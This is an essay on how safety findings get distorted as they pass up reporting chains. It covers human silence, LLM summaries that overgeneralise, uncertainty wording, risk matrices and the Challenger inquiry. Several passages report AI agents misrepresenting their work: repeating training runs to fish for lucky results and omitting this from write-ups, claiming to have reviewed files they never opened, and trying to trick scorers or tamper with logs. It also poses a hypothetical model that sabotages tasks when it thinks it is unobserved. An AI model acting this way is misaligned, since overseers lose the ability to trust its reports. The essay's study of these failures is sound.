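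In the early 2000s, Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and their colleagues extended research on the MUM effect to organisations. They studied software projects, which often run into serious trouble long before senior managers hear of it. In their experiments, participants read about a failing project, imagined working on it, and rated how willing they would be to report its true state. Participants were more inclined to think that someone should report the trouble when failure would do more damage, and when the trouble involved wrongdoing as well as bad luck. They were more willing to report it themselves when the organisation welcomed bad news, and less willing when they could easily hide the information from their superiors.

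The last condition describes evaluators at AI companies fairly well, since they may be the only people who have read the transcripts. Giving executives access to the logs could help, because an executive might find a problem there, and evaluators who know that others can look have less reason to keep quiet. We can't tell from the experiments how large either effect would be in practice, because participants risked nothing by saying they would report problems in an imaginary project.

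Nearly all these experiments lack real stakes. Participants are mostly strangers who will never work together again, and in the triclosan study they received €15 whatever they said. So the results probably understate how much people stay silent or deliberately slant what they pass on.

Other features of the laboratory setting probably made the loss larger than it would be at a company. The triclosan participants had to rely on memory, whereas a manager can keep the write-up open while summarising it, and a suspicious reader can go back to the original. The participants' conversations were open-ended and had no time limit, so they could ask questions, but only of the person immediately before them, while an executive could call the evaluators directly. By the fifth conversation, neither speaker had read the articles, so a question could no longer recover anything that earlier speakers had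 dropped.

### Summaries by language models

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee found that many language models' summaries made broader claims than the papers they summarised. A model has no launch date to meet, and it has the whole document available while it writes, so forgetting cannot explain what it leaves out.

The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes: a statement about the people in a study becoming one about a whole category of people, a past-tense result becoming a present-tense fact, and a description becoming a recommendation. In the coding-model case, "the model committed no sabotage in 200 trials" might become "the model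 does not sabotage its tasks", and then "the model can work without supervision".

In one of their real examples, the abstract of a study on a treatment for severely blocked leg arteries reported that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure a safe and effective treatment for such patients. This changed a report of what happened to the patients in one study into a statement about what a doctor can expect.

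The models differed widely. The following figures are for the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained at least one such broad claim.

| Summariser | Summaries with broad claims, simple request | Summaries with broad claims, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

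Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made broad claims more likely, for reasons that are unclear. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, where temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad claims, although the difference was close to significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made them in 40% of its summaries.

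Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by human experts in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so a long paper can be shortened without broadening its claims. But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a press office might have done no better than the models. The comparison also left out Claude, whose summaries were the most faithful of any model family in the test.

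Broader wording is not always a mistake, and some of the broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were surely true. They checked whether the original text had made each broad claim, not whether the evidence supported it, and a change of tense was enough to count. Their figures measure how often a summary went beyond its source, which is reasonable to measure when the reader has asked only for a summary. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that generalising can seem harmless or even helpful until you notice that it has changed the meaning of the research.

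Readers may not agree on how broad a claim is. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret general statements without numbers, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". An evaluator who writes "the model refuses dangerous requests" may mean that it usually did so in testing, while an executive may take it to mean that the model nearly always will.

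All ten models in the 2025 study are now out of date, so its percentages probably don't describe the systems that AI companies use today. Current models may still have the problem, though, since most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be part of the cause, because human raters tend to prefer confident answers that apply widely. If so, training would reproduce the pressure to please that Tullock saw in bureaucracies.

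### A hundred rewrites

A company might use language models at several steps of the reporting chain, each working from the previous one's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this by having small open models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, they split the resulting English text into separate factual claims and had a stronger model check these against the original.

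In one example, the original text was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it was about a bus that was fined. After a hundred, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. The text still read like an ordinary news item, so someone who saw only the last version would have had no particular reason to distrust it.

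Translating the texts through French caused little factual loss, but translating them through Thai caused much more. With a mix of several languages and models, the factual score was below 0.08 out of 1 after only ten rounds. Adding a slightly larger model slowed the decline a little.

People in a reporting chain restate findings rather than translate them, so the more relevant test is the one that asked models to rephrase a text while keeping its full meaning. Factual accuracy fell in that test too, and was still falling at the hundredth round, but the test used only 30 articles. The models were also tiny by current standards, at seven to nine billion parameters, and a real chain has only four or five steps. For a company in 2026, these results are better evidence that small errors can accumulate than of how fast they do.

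Setting the temperature almost to zero helped, as the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then became stable. More detailed instructions also helped. The accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee made things worse, but the task there was summary, not translation. A translation should keep everything, so rules about what to keep suit the task. A summary has to leave things out, and an instruction to avoid inaccuracies doesn't tell the model which qualifications the reader needs. "Always state the number of trials" might work better than "be accurate", although neither paper tested an instruction like that.

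### Models that report on their own experiments

When a model summarises someone else's paper, anyone who has the paper can check the summary against it. But when an AI agent writes up its own experiment, it decides which runs to report.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new method of training AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After Epoch AI adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

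The write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. After struggling to make progress, both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Both agents also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on.

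Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Neither was "no sabotage observed" in the coding-model case, and an agent could also arrive at that sentence by repeating runs and reporting only a clean one. Suppose a coding model sabotages 1% of its tasks. A batch of 200 trials will show no sabotage 13% of the time, since 0.99^200 is about 0.13. An agent that runs ten batches has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and could then truthfully report 200 trials without sabotage. The other nine batches would take little text to report, but a reader who knew about them would probably know that the model was unsafe, which could change the decision.

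Epoch AI's test covered a single research problem, so it can't show how often agents write misleading reports. It is also unclear how much the agents were cheating and how much they were confused, and results from newer models did not settle this. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published human method, which was probably in its training data, but did not mention where the idea came from.

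In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the transcript of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything.

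The researchers had planted defects in the material, and agents that overstated their coverage missed these defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. Letting an agent hand parts of the job to other agents increased the number of files opened, but the reports were still misleading.

Suppose a company asks such an agent to review the 200 transcripts in the coding-model case and count the trials in which the model seems to have recognised a test. If the agent opens only 120 transcripts, chosen at random, and spots every sign in them, it will find about 18 of the 30 suspect trials. If it then reports "200 transcripts reviewed, 18 suspect trials", the report will look more careful than most launch files, even though the agent skipped 80 transcripts and missed about 12 suspect trials.

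Research papers written entirely by AI have similar problems. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 such papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None of the papers met all the criteria scientists had set. The researchers also pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript, which is all that most readers of a report see.

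These findings don't mean that companies will stop using AI to write reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that, on a set of Epoch AI's own work tasks, the best models met about 65% of the standards Epoch applies to human work. That is good enough to save an evaluation team a lot of time, but the team still needs to check the result.

### When nobody can read the transcripts

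Sometimes there is too much material for people to check. In the summer of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. To read every transcript in that time, each investigator would have had to finish more than 70 a day.

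METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents" and that this affected some of the results. The AI classifier was especially poor at telling apart attempts to trick the automatic scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories in its count of messages.

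METR reported an unreliable reader well by naming the weakness near the start of the report and giving up a distinction that its tools couldn't support. But later summaries tend to leave out this kind of admission. An executive who reads that most messages on a certain day concerned cheating may never learn that an AI system sorted the messages, or how often it sorted them wrongly.

For a manager, the main difference between an AI-drafted report and a human one may be that incomplete work is harder to spot in the AI-drafted report. A tired evaluator who has read only 120 transcripts will often say so, or will write a report that looks rushed. In the 2026 experiments, agents that had done part of the work often produced the same confident account as agents that had done all of it. Polish and length, which executives might otherwise take as rough signs of care, are then very weak evidence of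 it.

If one model drafts the evaluation write-up, the launch file and the safety reviewers' briefing, it may omit or distort the same kinds of information each time. A second model that checks the first may share those tendencies, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. There is little evidence so far on how similar different models' omissions are.

Some of these failures are easy to catch. Smyth and colleagues could detect an overstated review by comparing the report with a record of which files the agent had opened, and a company could do the same automatically for every AI-drafted report. It could also count how many times an agent repeated an experiment and print that number beside the result. These checks would have exposed the missing files and the repeated runs, but they would not show whether an agent had opened a transcript and failed to notice that the model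 in it recognised the test.

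## Experiments on stating uncertainty in words, numbers and ranges

Readers can misunderstand a sentence even when it passes up a reporting chain unchanged. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that in March 1951 the board that produced US intelligence estimates, on which he served, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department planner asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

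Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack. This troubled him more than the planner's misreading, because the members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. Because the phrase was vague, people who disagreed widely had all approved the same document. The same might happen with "low risk" at an AI company's safety review.

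Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed the intelligence community and found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to numerical odds. Some colleagues liked it but others laughed, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

### Official meanings for probability words

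The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted official meanings for the words it uses to express probability. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the words that way. They showed 223 people from a US university community 13 sentences based on the report and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the sentences, others could also open the official table of meanings, and a third group saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

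Participants' answers were too close to the middle. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among those who saw no printed ranges, the median answer for "very unlikely", officially under 10%, was 33%. Letting participants look up the official meanings helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word helped more. It cut the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which was still well outside the range on the screen. Participants' attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain their answers.

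Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). In a summary for a meeting on the IPCC's communications, Budescu (2016) reported that printing the ranges was again highly beneficial.

An AI company that used such words would probably weaken both its strongest warnings and its strongest reassurances. The IPCC scale is also too coarse for very low rates, since its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%. The company in the coding-model example needs a sabotage rate below 1 in 100,000, but a model could sabotage its tasks at hundreds of times that rate and still be described as "exceptionally unlikely" to sabotage one.

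### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued it for all of them in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. It has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Some of its words also appear on the IPCC's scale with different meanings.

| Term | IPCC, 2007 report | ICD 203 |
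|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% |

Someone who puts the chance of a failure at 40% can therefore call it "unlikely" under one standard but not under the other. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that many organisations have scales like these, that the scales vary greatly, and that researchers have tested only a few.

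ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. An evaluator might judge sabotage equally unlikely after watching a model at work for a year or after one afternoon of tests, but should be more confident after the year. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, presumably because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

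The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, found little sign that the rule had helped with the confusing statements senior readers had complained about before it. Agencies still defined confidence differently. All of them gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but only some considered the possibility of deception, which would be the main worry with a model that may recognise tests. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default.

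Likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent, which is part of the difficulty. The university's paper gives the invented example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. An evaluator who calls sabotage "very unlikely" and then admits to low confidence has the same problem, and should probably weaken the first claim.

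Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, and the university's paper is an internal critique. Neither is an experiment on whether ICD 203 helps readers make better decisions.

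### Ranges and trust

People who produce statistics often leave out ranges because they fear that admitting doubt will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

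On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Among the 1,531 BBC readers, a range had no measurable effect on either. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries.

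This is good evidence that giving a range does little harm to the writer's credibility. It is weaker evidence that numbers are better than words, because the sentence gave readers much less information than the range did. A reader told only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" has some reason to trust it less.

Ranges may also do little to reduce trust because readers hardly register them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, participants did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, British participants who read that about 555 people a day were dying of COVID-19 rated the figure as no more uncertain when they also saw a range of 439 to 698. A safety report should sometimes reduce readers' trust in a number, so leaving that trust unchanged isn't always a success.

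van der Bles and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known whether a range was wide or narrow for its subject. A launch file can solve this by printing the required rate beside the range.

### Whether probabilities improve decisions

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in which participants, unlike those in the trust experiments, had decisions to make. Each participant had a virtual budget and chose whether to pay for salting the roads, with a penalty if unsalted roads froze. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

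The probability is useful because it helps people decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average when the chance of the loss is above C/L. In a later version of the experiment, with 354 students, salting cost $1,000 a day, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. If, for example, leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, salting would pay when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

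Suppose the forecast low is 34°F, two degrees above freezing, and forecast errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2°F, the chance of freezing is about 16% and the road manager should save the cost of salting. If it is 4°F, the chance is about 31% and the manager should salt. A manager who sees only the predicted temperature can't tell these two nights apart.

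*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) found that non-experts in several hypothetical settings made better decisions when given uncertainty estimates, although the best way to express the uncertainty varied. The participants could act on a probability directly, which an executive can do only if someone has also worked out the costs.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and there are few studies of managers. Studies of other professionals suggest that experts can misread statistics too. Padilla and colleagues cite a study that told gynaecologists that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms are 90% accurate, and that 9% of healthy women test positive. When asked how likely a woman who tested positive was to have cancer, 790 of 1,000 gynaecologists answered wrongly. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, of whom 9 test positive, as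 do about 89 of the other 990, so only about 9 in 98 women who test positive have the disease. After training in converting the percentages to counts like these, 870 gynaecologists answered correctly. An executive who hears that a sabotage detector is "90% accurate" faces the same problem, and converting the percentages to counts could help there too.

Managers' stated preferences are also only a rough guide. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* reports a small survey in which people interested in using such forecasts said they had a fairly high tolerance for uncertainty and false alarms. But a US Army general whom LeClerc quotes told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." A report can satisfy both preferences if it states the uncertainty in terms of the decision, as the probability of freezing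 did.

### Coloured cells

Many organisations summarise risks in a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a colour. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such a grid can give the worse colour to the smaller risk.

Suppose a company colours a loss of $10–100 million amber if its chance is below 10%, and red if its chance is 10–50%. A 9% chance of losing $90 million is amber, and an 11% chance of losing $11 million is red. The average losses are $8.1 million and $1.2 million, so the amber risk is nearly seven times as large as the red one.

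The ranking can be even worse when severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones, as they often are. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides both scales at 0.5. Risks that are low on both scales are green, those that are high on both are red, and the rest are amber. Among risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every green risk is larger than every amber one, if size is likelihood times severity. For example, a green risk with 0.375 on both scales has a size of 0.14, while an amber risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.60 has a size of 0.09. An executive who used the colors to choose the more serious of a green and an amber risk in this group would always be wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

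These examples assume that a company should rank risks by average loss. A company that mainly wants to avoid catastrophe might reasonably rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance with the same average loss. Cox's argument also shows only that a risk matrix can mislead people, not how often real ones do. Still, AI companies worry most about rare and severe outcomes, where a coarse matrix is least reliable.

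### One finding in four formats

The 200-trial finding from the invented coding-model case shows how much depends on the format.

| Format | What the executive sees | What the executive may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "Sabotage is very unlikely." | The model is probably safe enough, though readers will differ on what "very unlikely" means |
| Coloured cell | Green | Nothing here needs attention |
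| Point estimate | "Estimated sabotage rate: 0%" | The model meets any requirement |
| Range, threshold and main doubt | "No sabotage in 200 trials, so the rate could be as high as 1.5% (95% bound). Launch requires less than 0.001%. The model may have recognised 30 or more trials as tests. If it recognised them all, we have no bound on what it does when it thinks nobody is watching." | The test cannot settle the question |

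Only the last version lets the reader see that the test cannot answer the question. The third column is a prediction, because no one appears to have tried these versions on executives deciding on a real launch.

Each part of the last version is necessary. Without the threshold, 1.5% looks small, and without the doubt about recognition, the executive might simply pay for more trials. A report with the threshold but no range is worse than the green cell, because 0% is below 0.001% and the model seems to have passed. The point estimate of 0% also depends on an assumption that the reader never sees. If the evaluators had begun by treating every possible rate as equally likely, a standard formula applied to the same 200 trials would give an estimate of 1/202, or about 0.5%, which is roughly 500 times the limit.

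A company that wants to keep its coloured table could mark results like this one in grey, which would at least give an executive a reason to ask about them.

### Doubts that nobody can quantify

Evaluators may have no sound basis for estimating the probability that the model recognised all 200 trials. If they write "12%", an executive may treat a guess as a measurement. One of Kent's colleagues similarly accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision" with his chart. Kent partly agreed. He dropped his first chart, which had 11 levels, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief makes the same complaint about the seven bands of ICD 203 and proposes four.

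Vague words have the same problem, since "serious possibility" also rested on guesses and hid how far apart they were. It is better to state the unquantified doubt separately from the number. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the evidence behind it. In the coding-model case, the 1.5% bound expresses the direct uncertainty. The suspicion about recognition is indirect, and widening the range by an arbitrary amount would only hide it.

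Readers seem able to use a range and a confidence rating together. In experiments by Padilla and colleagues, participants made decisions about sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru, using a spread of possible overnight temperatures and a separate rating of the forecaster's confidence. Participants became more cautious when the spread was wider, and also when the forecaster was less confident.

A report can explain what would follow if a doubt proved correct without estimating how likely that is, as in "If the model recognised every trial, we have no bound." ODNI similarly tells analysts to explain what would follow if their assumptions proved wrong.

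An executive still has to choose, but may need only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose a month of better tests would cost $5 million and reliably reveal whether the model commits sabotage when it thinks it is unobserved, and launching a model that does would cost $100 million. By the same C/L rule, the tests are worth paying for if the chance that the model commits such sabotage is above 5%. They are worth paying for at both 12% and 30%, so the executive doesn't have to decide which is right, only whether the evidence is good enough to rule out anything above 5%.

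Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He warned that readers would stop noticing the word if writers used it for trivial things. That is a reason to put the main doubt in the summary and leave the minor ones in the write-up. He also knew that readers push for numbers, and that analysts who said an estimate was impossible could expect the reply, "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?"

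A caveat written separately from the number it qualifies is easily lost when someone passes the number on. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from the pages of warnings, so they printed a red notice across the tables against using them without the full warnings.

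## The space shuttle accident inquiries

NASA lost two space shuttles in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Investigators collected the slides, memos and meeting records behind the decisions and questioned the people who had made them. Their reports show how warnings moved up through an organisation where, unlike in the relay experiments, contracts, careers and lives were at stake.

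Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, and most joints had two rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* attributes the accident to the failure of these seals in one joint of the right booster. Engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in the cold, but the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the recommendation.

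### Four levels of review

Before each flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels. At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified in writing that their hardware was ready. At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. The project manager for the boosters was Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. At Level II, Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme. At Level I, Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review.

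The O-rings were not designed to withstand hot gas, so the first erosion, in November 1981, was a sign that something was wrong. The Rogers Commission's appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* describes, flight by flight, what inspectors found and what managers then told each review.

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Description at the next Level I review |
|---|---|---|
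| November 1981 | Erosion in a joint between segments | None |
| August 1984 | Erosion in two joints, and soot past a ring for the first time | "Allowable" erosion |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past the first ring in four joints | "Acceptable risk" |
| August 1985 | Erosion in two places on one ring | "Within experience base" |
| November 1985 | Erosion in two joints, and gas past a ring in one | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

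At Challenger's review on 15 January 1986, Mulloy reported no anomalies from the flight that had taken off three days earlier. Marshall had held a review on 13 January, before anyone could inspect that flight's boosters, which turned out to have damage in three joints. A reader could not tell from "no anomalies" how much anyone had checked, as with "no sabotage observed" in the coding-model case.

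The January 1985 flight is the clearest example of how the account lost detail. Its O-rings were at 53°F at launch, the coldest of any flight until then. On 8 February, Thiokol gave Mulloy a detailed briefing, which takes up 26 charts in the appendix. Four days later, an 18-page version for another board at Marshall still included the point that low temperature had made "blow-by", the escape of gas past a ring, more likely. According to the Rogers Commission, the version for Level I on 21 February was a single page, although the appendix has two charts. Its conclusion was "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", and it did not mention temperature.

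The word "redundancy" was misleading. In December 1982 NASA had reclassified the field joints between segments as parts without a dependable backup. Tests had shown that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. Mulloy and several colleagues still thought the second ring would work unless the sizes of the parts combined in the worst possible way, and they may have been sincere. But most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall also listed the joints under their old classification, so a senior reader had little reason to question the word.

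In April 1985 the first ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all. The erosion was 0.171 inches deep, although Thiokol's model had put the maximum possible at 0.090 inches. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which in principle stops flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's flight. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, but a 1983 change meant to streamline reporting had ended the requirement to report most other safety problems there. The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem lists from 1984 and 1985 had gone to Level II management.

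Some of the evidence did reach NASA headquarters in August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave a briefing that covered every earlier case of O-ring damage and described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical". They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. The Rogers Commission thought the history in this briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Headquarters had the evidence and a reassuring conclusion in the same document, and acted on the conclusion. Decision-makers who receive evidence with a conclusion may therefore not use the evidence to check it.

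### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. In a first call with Thiokol at 5:45 p.m., two Marshall managers heard different messages. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, told the Rogers Commission that he had heard a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

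Thirty-four people took part in a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers went through about 14 charts, some handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that at ignition a ring must move into place within a fraction of a second, while the joint is starting to open. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to help. He also described how, after the January 1985 flight, soot had turned the grease between the rings as black as coal.

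Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Managers at Marshall objected that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by, so temperature did not seem to distinguish flights with blow-by from those without it. Mulloy also objected to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and said a 53°F limit might make NASA wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

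Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

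Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this evening it had somehow ended up trying to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. This reversal of the burden of proof decided the matter, because inconclusive evidence that would otherwise have delayed the launch was no longer enough to stop it. Hardy, however, told the Commission that the discussion had been much like many others before earlier flights. Both men had reasons to see it as they did, since Lund had changed his recommendation and Hardy had helped to change it.

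A similar exchange took place the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division of the contractor Rockwell, told his managers in Florida to make clear to NASA that Rockwell considered it unsafe to launch. One of them told the meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small additional risk that nobody could quantify, and went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for again appearing to want proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident, but within a few hours Rockwell's clear judgment that it was unsafe to launch had become a statement that a careful listener could take as approval with reservations.

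The O-ring dispute went no higher than Marshall. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that bad weather had driven off the ships meant to recover the boosters from the sea, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but not joint temperature, and that the Thiokol matter was a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. The criteria led managers to report the risk to the parachutes but not the risk to the crew, because nobody had foreseen the need for a temperature limit on the joint.

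At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been settled. This was accurate in that Thiokol had signed a recommendation to launch, but they left out that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch and that their managers had overruled them. Including this would have taken one sentence. Aldrich, Moore, launch director James Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had had the information about temperature.

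### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000.

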